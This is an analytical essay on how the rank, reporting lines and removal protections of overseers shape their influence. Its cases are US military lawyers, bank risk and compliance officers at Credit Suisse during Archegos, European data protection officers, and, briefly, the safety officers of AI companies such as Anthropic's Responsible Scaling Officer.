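The available figures mostly measure the offices' workload. By the end of their first year, the Army's prosecutors had reviewed more than 9,500 criminal investigations and exercised authority over 5,600 of them, according to an Army report quoted in *Dividing the caseload* (2026), a blog post on military justice reform. The post asks whether commanders now decide so few cases that the prosecutors should take over the rest. The Air Force's office handled almost 1,000 cases on an average day in fiscal year 2025. These figures don't show whether the prosecutors decide better than commanders did.

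Trial figures are hard to interpret too. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Department of the Air Force tried 137 people in general courts-martial, the most serious kind, 25 per cent fewer than the year before. It convicted 105 of them (77 per cent). These totals cover every type of offence and include older cases that commanders had sent to trial. Even a figure for the new office alone would be ambiguous, because a fall in trials could mean that prosecutors were dropping weak cases that a commander would have pursued, or that they were being too cautious.

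Military Times' *Incidents of sexual assault, harassment continue to drop in US military* (2026) reports survey estimates that the share of active-duty women sexually assaulted fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent, and the share of men from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent. But the estimated number of service members assaulted had already fallen from about 35,900 in 2021 to 29,000 in 2023, before the prosecutors had decided any cases. Training, leadership and changes in who enlists could all affect these numbers.

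In a more direct test, independent lawyers would review a sample of case files from before and after December 2023, with the decisions hidden, and judge which cases deserved a trial. If the prosecutors' decisions matched the reviewers' judgements more often than the commanders' had, that would be good evidence that transferring the decisions from commanders to prosecutors improved them.

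## Do senior risk and compliance officers restrain their firms better?

Economists can test whether banks with higher-ranking overseers come to less harm, because banks publish their losses and the pay of their top executives. The same question is hard to test in an army.

A bank's chief risk officer is responsible for managing the risk of losses across all its businesses. The officer's department typically limits how much the bank stands to lose if a client cannot pay. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which followed a $5.5 billion loss, describes how the bank applied such limits. A trade that would take a client over its limit needed approval from the credit risk department. Another limit was based on a simulated market crash. The investment bank's chief risk officer had to approve any breach of that limit above $125 million, and so could veto an exception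 by refusing to approve it.

A chief compliance officer is responsible for making sure the firm obeys the law and its own rules. Depending on the firm, the officer may be able to refuse a client, hold up a payment or stop staff from trading in a particular share. Credit Suisse's compliance staff had less power when they were worried about a client's reputation. Under the bank's policy, the business unit that dealt with the client was responsible for starting a formal review, and a senior employee of that unit had to approve the submission.

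### An index of risk officers' standing

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013, is the best-known test. It covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (firms that own banks), which together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings for 1994 to 2009 to build a risk management index with six components. Four concern the risk officer, and two concern the board committee that oversees risk.

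| Component | 1994 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 40% | 100% |
| That person is an executive officer | 29% | 65% |
| That person is among the five best-paid executives | 11% | 44% |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 20% | 31% |
| An independent director on the committee has worked in finance | 31% | 57% |
| The committee meets more often than the average bank's | – | – |

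They combined these into one score with a statistical method that gives most weight to components that tend to rise and fall together.

They use the pay ratio to measure the risk officer's power relative to the chief executive's. They excluded the risk officer's stock and options because an officer who holds many of them has less reason to restrain risk-taking, as in Landier and his co-authors' model.

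However, the pay ratio usually isn't based on the risk officer's actual pay. American companies need only disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli mostly assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. They point out that this overstates the pay of weak risk officers and so makes an effect harder to find. But the assumption also means that the ratio partly measures how evenly a bank pays its top executives.

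### How much less risk?

Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, which was 4.7 per cent across the sample. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk 5.4 per cent lower when Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with each other, and 13.2 per cent lower when they compared each bank with itself in other years. An average fall of 4.7 per cent would become about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent, which is a modest difference.

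The results for the financial crisis are more striking. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans, and annual stock returns roughly 9 percentage points higher. The economists warn against relying on the exact figures, because this comparison can't account for unmeasured differences between banks.

Some scores fit the pattern. Wells Fargo scored 1.27 before the crisis and JPMorgan Chase 1.18, while Citigroup, which needed a large government rescue, scored 0.48. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score, 0.14, and its bank failed in 2009. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, and nearly collapsed in 2008, which forced it to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

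The estimates also shrank between versions of the research. In a working paper with the same title, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that high-scoring banks held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the later version, neither link was significant once they accounted for the unusual behaviour of the largest banks. The estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the index on tail risk fell from 0.62 standard deviations to about 0.19, although they had also changed their definition of tail risk and added years of data.

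### The officer or the board?

A high score can reflect a powerful risk officer, an attentive board committee or both. To learn about rank, we need to separate the two, as Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) did in their *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"*.

Banks that paid their risk officer more relative to the chief executive had slightly lower tail risk than other banks, though the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The quality of the board committee made no difference. In the comparison of each bank with itself over time, neither pay nor committee quality had a significant effect. The estimate for pay hardly changed, but its margin of error grew, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

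In the crisis years, the board committee seemed to matter more than the risk officer's pay. Banks with an experienced and active committee had fewer bad loans, better stock returns and somewhat lower tail risk. Banks with a better-paid risk officer earned higher profits relative to their assets, but their tail risk was not significantly lower.

The 13.2 per cent result is also fragile. The economists recalculated the weights of the six components every year, so a bank's score could change even if its risk management didn't. When they kept the weights constant for the whole period, the estimate halved and was no longer statistically significant.

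Some separate evidence suggests that the officer's own standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who found that borrowers defaulted less often on mortgages from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. The study covers one kind of loan, but it looks at decisions a risk manager could plausibly have influenced, whereas a share price depends on many other things.

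### Cautious banks may choose both

A bank whose directors dislike risk will probably approve fewer risky loans and also appoint a senior risk officer. If the bank then does well in a crisis, the risk officer will appear to have restrained it, even if the directors would have rejected the same loans without one.

The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer to manage it, which would make strong officers look less effective than they are.

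Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each by studying how banks responded to Russia's financial crisis in 1998. If banks match their risk officers to their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most. Instead, banks with high tail risk in 1998 had lower scores than others over the next decade, and their scores rose no faster. This suggests that a bank's lasting attitude to risk shapes both its lending and its choice of risk officer, as a sceptic would suspect.

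Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of its attitude to risk only if that attitude stays the same. The attitude may change, for example when a new chief executive cuts risky lending and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

To deal with this, the economists needed a factor that would change a bank's score without otherwise affecting its risk. They used the average rise in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. A bank may copy its peers, but its own plans should have little influence on them. With this method, higher scores were still associated with lower tail risk, though only at the 10 per cent significance level. The method would fail if something else had affected banks of a particular size in those years and changed their later risk. A 1999 law that relaxed restrictions on banks' activities is an obvious candidate.

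Another method, which uses each bank's history to account for the effect of past risk on its current controls, implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index would cut tail risk by more than half. That is hard to believe when the other estimates range from 5 to 13 per cent. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that strong risk management can reduce tail risk, but they also think that changes in banks' attitudes matter and that the two are very difficult to tell apart.

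### When the risk officer reports to the board

Before the financial crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, a draft of an article published in 2012, examined whether the reporting line mattered. They collected data on 372 American banks in 2006, but could study reporting lines in at most 85 of them.

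Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and profits than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives mainly want growth, which raises their pay and prestige, and so judge risks differently from a risk officer. Most of their other measures of risk management, which included whether the risk officer sat on the executive board, showed no significant link with performance.

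If this is right, the reporting line matters more than the officer's grade. But the study covers a small number of banks over a single crisis, so it can't compare a bank with itself before and after a change of reporting line. Cautious directors may well be more likely to want to hear from the risk officer directly, in which case their caution could explain the result. Ellul and Yerramilli also added a related question to their index, which was whether the managers' risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive. With that question included, the index had no significant effect when they compared each bank with itself over time.

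A direct line to the board also helps only if the board wants less risk than the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues describe two international studies that cast doubt on whether boards do. Beltratti and Stulz found that among 98 banks, those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. Erkens and colleagues found that among 296 financial firms, those with more independent boards had worse stock returns. Shareholders gain from risks that pay off, and before 2007 the boards representing them may have pushed banks to take more risk. Such a board could also have overruled a risk officer who brought it an objection.

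Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large American banks have had to make their chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer can attend the executives' meetings and still take concerns directly to the committee. But the chief executive may control the officer's pay and, unless a rule prevents it, fire the officer.

### Who should compliance officers report to?

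Companies disagree more about compliance officers, partly because the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, has a claim to supervise them.

| The compliance officer reports to | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The general counsel | Executives consult lawyers early, so the officer hears about plans while they can still change | The general counsel's job is to defend the company, and may conflict with exposing its faults |
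| The chief executive | The officer has high status and can get a quick decision | The chief executive may be the person who needs checking |
| The board | The officer can challenge the chief executive | Directors meet rarely and know little about daily business, and colleagues may confide less in the officer |

In voluntary general guidance from November 2023, the inspector general of the US health department advises health care companies not to let the compliance officer lead or report to the legal or financial department. Under the guidance, the officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. In addition to this reporting line, the guidance recommends that the officer have enough stature to deal with other senior leaders as an equal.

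The Justice Department doesn't prescribe a structure, but its questions for prosecutors include whether compliance staff have direct access to the board, who decides their pay, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of a compliance concern. The last question is the most useful because it is about real authority, which an organisation chart can't show. It rightly includes changed deals, because compliance officers, like military lawyers, may have most influence at the planning stage.

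As noted earlier, an officer outside the legal department may hear less, which is a possible drawback of the inspector general's advice. Embedded officers would lose the most information by becoming independent, because they sit inside a business unit and learn about deals as they happen. Suppose an embedded officer notices 80 per cent of dangerous deals but objects to only half of those, because the unit's head writes the officer's evaluation. Suppose also that an independent officer at headquarters notices half of dangerous deals but objects to 80 per cent of those. Both would object to 40 of every 100 dangerous deals.

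An AI company might place one safety officer with the team that builds a model and another outside it, in the hope that the first will be well informed and the second independent. Credit Suisse had such an arrangement for risk.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Its business with Credit Suisse was mostly in swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos if a share rose and Archegos paid the bank if it fell. As security, Archegos deposited margin, a percentage of each position's initial value. This was the bank's main protection if the shares fell sharply and Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

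Two teams monitored the risk from Archegos. Prime Services Risk was part of the business that served Archegos, and its head reported to the head of that business. The credit risk department was independent of the business and set the limits. Prime Services Risk could see every position but not Archegos's credit rating. The credit risk department knew the rating and Archegos's finances, but its main computer system did not show individual positions, so it had to ask Prime Services Risk for them.

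The Credit Suisse report doesn't name most of the people involved, but it gives their posts.

| Post, from junior to senior | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk analyst for Archegos | Archegos kept breaching its limits | Asked for higher margins and warned his superiors |
| Head of the in-house risk unit, a managing director | The breaches, and how much extra margin stricter rules would require | Negotiated with Archegos on softer terms |
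| Two co-heads of the business | Received weekly reports that featured Archegos | Little, since neither thought this part of the business was his |
| The investment bank's chief risk officer, chief operating officer and head of equities | The breaches and the low margins | Discussed them in committee but did not tell anyone more senior |
| The investment bank's chief executive and the whole bank's chief risk officer | Nothing that they recalled before 24 March 2021 | Learned of the problem two days before the default |

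Thomas Gottstein, the bank's chief executive, told reporters, "I was not even aware of the existence of Archegos", according to Fortune (2021).

The junior staff did object. In April 2020 the bank's potential exposure to Archegos, an estimate of its near-worst loss if Archegos defaulted, was $203 million, ten times the limit. The credit risk department asked whether the business was comfortable with the margins, and the business said it was. By August the potential exposure had reached $528 million, and the department now insisted that Archegos pay higher margins if it wanted to add to its bets on rising shares.

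The head of the in-house unit asked the department to judge Archegos by a milder simulated crash, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20 per cent instead of 30. The department agreed, but Archegos was over the limit even on the milder test.

In early September the analyst told his supervisor that the in-house unit had lost everyone he would trust "to have a backbone" and that a salesperson now ran it. The new head had spent 13 years in sales and marketing and had never held a risk job. The supervisor agreed that the unit was managing the risk badly. The two of them raised the matter with the unit, which told them it was making progress.

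Later that month the department raised Archegos with a new committee, which the investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired. The committee set no deadline for fixing the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

In February 2021 the department proposed asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos eventually provided $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money it already held at the bank. Software engineers told the head of the in-house unit that applying the stricter rules on Archegos's other account to its swaps would require $3 billion more. Investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure to the credit risk department. He had an analyst draft softer rules that required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.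 On 8 March the committee decided to request $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week.

### Why nobody stopped it

Credit Suisse's risk officers had enough formal authority. The bank's contract let it raise margins on three days' notice, and its rules required the credit risk department to approve any trade that would take a client over its limit. The approval requirement failed because traders relied on the in-house unit instead of checking the limit before trading, so nobody asked the department for approval.

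When asked for approval, the risk officers usually gave it. In early 2021 the department downgraded Archegos's credit rating but also recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed at most $10 million for a client with the new rating, so the increase needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer approved. Around the same time, the bank's two risk teams arranged for both the business and the risk department to approve any payment to Archegos. Between 11 and 19 March, both approved payments totaling $2.4 billion. Archegos was entitled to this money unless the bank first demanded more margin, so refusing would have meant starting the confrontation everyone had avoided.

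One reason for the leniency was that staff took the warnings less seriously. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and errors in the new figures led both risk teams to discount them. Breaches were also common, and in October 2020 internal auditors counted more than 1,000 open ones. Those caused by new trades or changes in security had been open for 47 days on average. But staff trusted the simulated crashes more, and these produced the same warning about Archegos.

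The risk department had also adopted the business's priorities. In late 2020 it argued for a temporary exception, partly on the grounds that a sudden increase in margin might do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". The department's separate hierarchy had not prevented this, as Luban's work on military lawyers would also lead us to expect.

Staff cuts made matters worse. Of the 94 managing directors who worked in risk in 2019, 37 had left by March 2021, mostly involuntarily, and the bank replaced them largely by promoting more junior staff. The replacements had the same rank but less experience. One analyst in the in-house unit was responsible for about 100 clients.

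The investigators found that senior risk staff failed to support their junior colleagues with any urgency. But the investment bank's chief risk officer had high rank, an independent reporting line and most of the relevant facts, and still let Archegos continue. A higher rank would have helped the analyst only if he had stayed willing to object, and he might have lost that willingness in a job where he also had to answer for the bank's relationship with a major client.

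The chief risk officer for the whole bank might have acted differently, but the escalation rules probably kept the case from reaching that level. In August 2020, Archegos exceeded its simulated-crash limit by about $600 million. A breach that size required the signature of the investment bank's chief risk officer, but only breaches above $1 billion went to the global chief credit officer.

The investigators worked for a committee of the bank's own directors, who had an interest in an account that blamed the failure on people below them. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that US rules require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports, and that the investigators did not discuss this duty. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of the two subsidiaries that held the Archegos trades.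 If he read such reports, someone near the top could have known about the breaches much earlier.

The broadcaster KION reported that the bank punished 23 employees and fired nine of them, including its chief risk officer, Lara Warner. According to the investigators, Warner did not recall hearing of Archegos earlier than two days before it defaulted. Holding the top overseer responsible gives the next one a reason to find out about large breaches. It does less to help the analyst, because the people above him already knew about the breaches.

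## Can an overseer be protected from superiors?

A separate reporting line can free overseers from the people whose decisions they check, but the overseers still answer to whoever heads that line. The most senior lawyers in the American armed forces, for example, answer to the Defense Secretary and the President.

### What the law protects

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a Judge Advocate General, who heads the service's uniformed lawyers and advises its leaders. The Army's statute, *Judge Advocate General, Deputy Judge Advocate General, and general officers* in the U.S. Code, sets a four-year term. It also bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice, or with the ability of lawyers in military units to advise their commanders. The other services have similar rules.

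The ban protects giving advice, but nobody has to ask for it or follow it. The ban binds only the Defense Department, not the President or the Justice Department.

The law doesn't mention removal either. Until 2004 it said the President could end the Judge Advocate General's appointment at any time. Congress deleted that sentence when it added the ban, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, but put no limit on removal in its place. The next section of the code allows removal of the Chief of Army Reserve "for cause", which normally means for a good reason such as misconduct, and Congress could have used the same words for the Judge Advocate General. The Supreme Court held in 1897, in *Parsons v. United States*, that a fixed term did not stop the President from dismissing a federal prosecutor early, which weakens the argument that Congress meant to guarantee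 the Judge Advocate General the full four years.

Congress also tried to strengthen these lawyers by raising their rank. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several of them warned against torturing detainees, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend important meetings. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026) describes how Congress raised the posts to three stars in 2008 and made the third star optional again in a law passed in 2016. The services kept appointing three-star officers until 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the posts to two stars. Higher rank helped these lawyers get into meetings but did not make them harder to dismiss.

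### The dismissals of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Hegseth announced that he was seeking new Judge Advocates General for all three services. JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025) reported that he had fired all three incumbents. ABA Journal's *Top military lawyers are fired; will replacements allow more aggressive battlefield approach?* noted that the New York Times also named three.

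The better-supported number is two: Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force. The Navy's post was already vacant. Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds, who was filling in, had notified the Navy's lawyers that her predecessor, Vice Admiral Christopher French, retired at his own request on 1 January. Military.com's *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025) reported that Reynolds stayed on after the announcement. Navy Times' *Navy welcomes service's next top uniformed lawyer* (2025) reported that a Marine general took over from her in August, and cited an Associated Press report that the administration had planned to replace French anyway.

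Hegseth said the fired military lawyers weren't "well suited" to the job. He told reporters he wanted no "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reported.

Berger had recently raised legal objections, two of which Bertrand describes in *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers*, an October 2025 CNN report that cites unnamed sources. In January Berger was sceptical about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement, and the Defense Department's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs. In February his office questioned whether it was legal to fire large numbers of recently hired civilian staff, and the same official refused to discuss it with them.

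The timing suggests that Berger lost his job because of his objections, but doesn't prove it. Hegseth had been criticising military lawyers as a group since at least his 2024 book, and CNN described no similar dispute involving Plummer.

The Senate later confirmed two National Guard lawyers, both two-star generals, as the new top lawyers for the Army and Air Force. Sources told CNN that Hegseth's staff had asked candidates more about vaccine mandates and transgender troops than about how they interpreted the law. Choosing successors this way can change the advice leaders receive even if no one interferes with a particular legal opinion.

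### The lawyers who stayed

A dismissal can also affect overseers who keep their jobs. In the earlier illustrative figures, a senior overseer with a personal cost of 5 needed to be 15 per cent confident of harm before objecting. If a real prospect of dismissal raised that cost to 50, the overseer would need to be 60 per cent confident, even if their objections were still as likely to succeed. A junior overseer whose cost rose from 30 to 40 would need to be certain of harm.

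Two military lawyers told CNN that they had become more nervous about giving independent opinions because they feared losing their jobs, and one Army lawyer said that no colleague was trying to "rock the boat". But a Navy lawyer said it was unwise to stray far from what the law required, because a future administration might examine today's advice. This evidence comes from a few anonymous interviews, and nobody has published a count of objections before and after the dismissals.

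Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Defense Secretary to notify the armed services committees, and give them a reason, within five days after a Judge Advocate General's early removal takes effect. The committees cannot reverse the removal, and the law does not define an adequate reason. A former military lawyer quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) feared that the department would give only a generic reason. The armed forces often cite a "loss of trust and confidence", the phrase the Army Secretary used when removing the Army's chief special prosecutor in 2023.

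The rule also doesn't cover retirements or other senior lawyers. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, retired nearly a year early in 2026. He told Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, that he wanted to be with his family, and there is no public evidence that anyone pushed him out. If someone had, the rule would not have required the department to explain it to Congress.

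### The memorandum of 11 March 2026

A superior can also weaken overseers by giving their work to someone else. Critics suspected Hegseth of doing this when he ordered each service to review how it divides legal work between its Judge Advocate General and its general counsel, who is a political appointee. The order is *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

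The memorandum recommends that the Judge Advocates General handle military justice, the law of armed conflict and other operational law, and issue the deciding legal opinions on these subjects in coordination with the general counsels. The general counsels would handle civilian matters such as contracts, property and cases in federal court. The services could depart from this division, but their proposals had to preserve the Judge Advocates General's statutory independence. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make any changes.

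The memorandum also allows a service secretary to again recommend a Judge Advocate General for a third star. It requires rating chains to reflect that either the general counsels or the Judge Advocates General direct all legal work. This requirement might reduce commanders' influence over Army lawyers' evaluations, but the memorandum does not require commanders to stop writing them.

Hegseth argued that legal offices had become bloated and that civilian work kept military lawyers away from commanders who needed quick advice (*Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*, Olay, 2026). Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former judge advocate, agreed that some of the work belonged with civilians and hoped the services would place more lawyers close to commanders. Dickinson found in interviews that lawyers have more influence when they work alongside troops,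 which supports the case for placing them closer.

Opponents doubted the motive for the review. An unnamed insider told Defense One, in *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), that the aim was probably to move legal decisions to political appointees, who would be more responsive. A critic quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) thought senior leaders wanted more "yes" men. Retired Air Force lawyer Steven Lepper called the message hypocritical because the administration had itself approved sending more than 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges.

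The text leaves the most sensitive subjects with the uniformed lawyers, so it does not by itself support the critics' worst fears. Their suspicion rests mainly on what Hegseth had done before. The best test would be whether general counsels start settling questions about military operations.

It would be difficult to check from outside whether an overseer is protected from superiors. Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reported that Hegseth disbanded the independent, 13-member Military Justice Review Panel in 2025. That panel reported to Congress. In May 2026 he set up a standing panel under the Defense Department's general counsel to review the whole military legal system, and it reports to him. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) found that at least one service had submitted its plan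 under the March memorandum, but the department would not describe any findings.

### Overruling the lawyer on the boat strikes

Superiors can also leave the lawyer in place and get a different opinion elsewhere. On 2 September 2025, American forces began attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had raised legal concerns in August. According to The Independent, several of NBC's sources identified him as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ overrules lawyer who warned boat strikes could 'legally expose' military* cites NBC's report that the Justice Department overruled him after he warned that the strikes could "legally expose" service members.

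The government's account conflicts with this. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told CNN in October that no lawyer involved had questioned the strikes' legality, and that lawyers had advised in advance that the strikes were permissible. Just Security notes that a Washington Post article quoted an anonymous official who also denied any dissent, but that it also reported the removal of government lawyers who had raised concerns. The reports of Meagher's objection rest on unnamed sources, and neither his advice nor the Justice Department's opinion was public when those reports appeared.

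If NBC is right, the episode may not have broken the non-interference rule. Meagher gave his advice, but the government followed different advice from the Justice Department, which the rule does not cover. That choice does not show which side was right about the law, although many outside experts have questioned the strikes' legality.

Commanders still sometimes consulted military lawyers. Admiral Frank Bradley sought advice from his command's top lawyer before ordering a second strike on survivors of the first, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). But Lepper said serving lawyers had told him that nobody asked for their views on the larger legal opinions and that their role was only to carry them out.

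An officer who still believes an order is illegal has few good options. CNN reported, in an article carried by KRDO, that military guidance suggested such officers consider requesting retirement. Retiring spares the officer from taking part, but it also removes the person who objected, as resigning does at AI companies.

### Data protection officers in Europe

European Union law limits the reasons for dismissing one kind of overseer, the data protection officer. Many organisations that handle personal data must appoint one to advise them and monitor whether they obey the law, but the officer has no veto. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do this work, may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and must let the officer report directly to top management. In their guidance, European regulators count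 a delayed promotion or a refused benefit as a penalty.

This rule is weak because it depends on why the employer acted, and employers can nearly always give another reason. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after appointing her, and said it was outsourcing the work. Under the GDPR alone, she would have had to argue that the outsourcing was a pretext.

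The GDPR protects data protection officers only from dismissal for doing their job, but German law also makes the employer justify the dismissal. If the law requires an employer to have an officer, it can dismiss that officer only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify immediate dismissal. A reorganisation doesn't normally qualify. Leistritz, an employer in a dispute with its officer, argued that this went further than EU law permitted. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may add such protection, as long as employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualities or fails to do the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided in the officer's favour.

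This protection does not prevent removal for a conflict of interest. X-FAB Dresden removed its data protection officer from that role because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees and handles their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another of their roles involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The Federal Labour Court then upheld the removal.

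Both cases show that courts will enforce the rules, but not that protected officers object more often. Twenty-five European regulators examined the position of data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. They found that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. A better test of whether protection leads to more objections would compare German officers with similar ones in countries that offer only the GDPR's basic protection.

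The EU uses a stricter rule for its own institutions. Their data protection officers serve for three to five years. An institution can dismiss one early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator, consents.

### Heads of risk in European banks

Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function (the supervisory board or the non-executive directors). The 2024 amendments extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, and member states had to apply them from January 2026.

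The directive does not list acceptable reasons for removal. A chief executive who dislikes a warning can still ask for the head of risk to be removed, but has to persuade directors who are supposed to oversee the executives. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, a significant bank should also promptly tell its regulator about the removal and the main reasons for it.

HBOS, a British bank, shows why the board's attitude matters. In 2005, years before the EU rule existed, it dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. Moore later told Parliament that he had warned the bank about growing too fast. HBOS said it had removed him in a reorganisation, and an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, supported the bank. HBOS needed rescuing in 2008. If its directors accepted the executives' explanation, requiring them to approve the dismissal would have made little difference.

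No study seems to have isolated the effect of the approval rule. Aebi and colleagues linked a direct reporting line to the board with better results at American banks during the financial crisis, but they did not study removal.

| Overseer | Who can remove the overseer | Permitted grounds | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Judge Advocate General | The President or Defense Secretary | The statute sets no limit | Congress receives a reason afterwards |
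| Data protection officer, GDPR minimum | The employer | Anything except doing the job | Courts can review it, and regulators can fine the employer |
| Data protection officer, Germany | The employer | Just cause | Courts can reverse it |
| Data protection officer, EU institution | The institution | No longer meeting the conditions for the job | A regulator must consent first |
| Head of risk, EU bank | Executives, with the supervisory board's approval | The directive lists none | The regulator can question the bank |

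### Who removes a bad overseer?

An overseer whom nobody can remove is also hard to hold to account. Unlike the President, the Judge Advocates General are not elected. Retired Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap, who opposed the dismissals, accepts in *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025) that a new administration is entitled to leaders who will carry out its lawful policies. Overseers can also misuse their influence. Tim Parlatore, Hegseth's personal lawyer, complained that military lawyers regularly recommend removing commanders with no public explanation beyond a "loss of trust and confidence".

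Tenure protection can still allow an overseer to be removed. West proposes that Congress allow the dismissal of a Judge Advocate General only for good cause, which would include incompetence and misconduct. Dunlap adds that the politically appointed general counsels already give an administration lawyers who share its aims.

A government that can reject advice has less need to dismiss the adviser. NBC reported that the administration went ahead with the boat strikes despite Meagher's objection. This argument is weaker for an overseer with a veto, who could block good decisions for years. Giving such an overseer secure tenure is safer if a higher body can override individual vetoes and has to record its reasons, because that body can then correct a mistake without removing the overseer.

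The protection is weak if the superior decides whether the cause for removal is good enough, but a court can take years to decide. X-FAB first tried to remove its officer in December 2017, and the Federal Labour Court did not settle the matter until June 2023. The Leistritz officer waited four years to learn that her dismissal was invalid.

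## What authority do safety overseers hold inside AI companies?

AI companies write most of the rules for their own safety overseers and can change those rules. A safety officer's position usually depends on a policy that the company adopted voluntarily. By contrast, Germany's Federal Labour Court could overturn a data protection officer's dismissal because a statute protected her post.

Since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. These frameworks are the best public evidence of who can stop a release, but they rarely explain whom an overseer reports to or who can dismiss them.

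### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the fullest description of a single overseer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, checks that safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy. The main decisions go through four steps:

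1. Every three to six months, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy.
4. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticisms to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

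The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after it is made. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially tempting.

The third step is a consent requirement, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. Its governance section also doesn't specify who the officer reports to, set a term of office or limit the grounds for dismissal. Anthropic explains in its introduction to the Trust that, in a typical corporation, the board oversees the chief executive, who manages the employees. The officer may therefore have to refuse a chief executive who can replace them.

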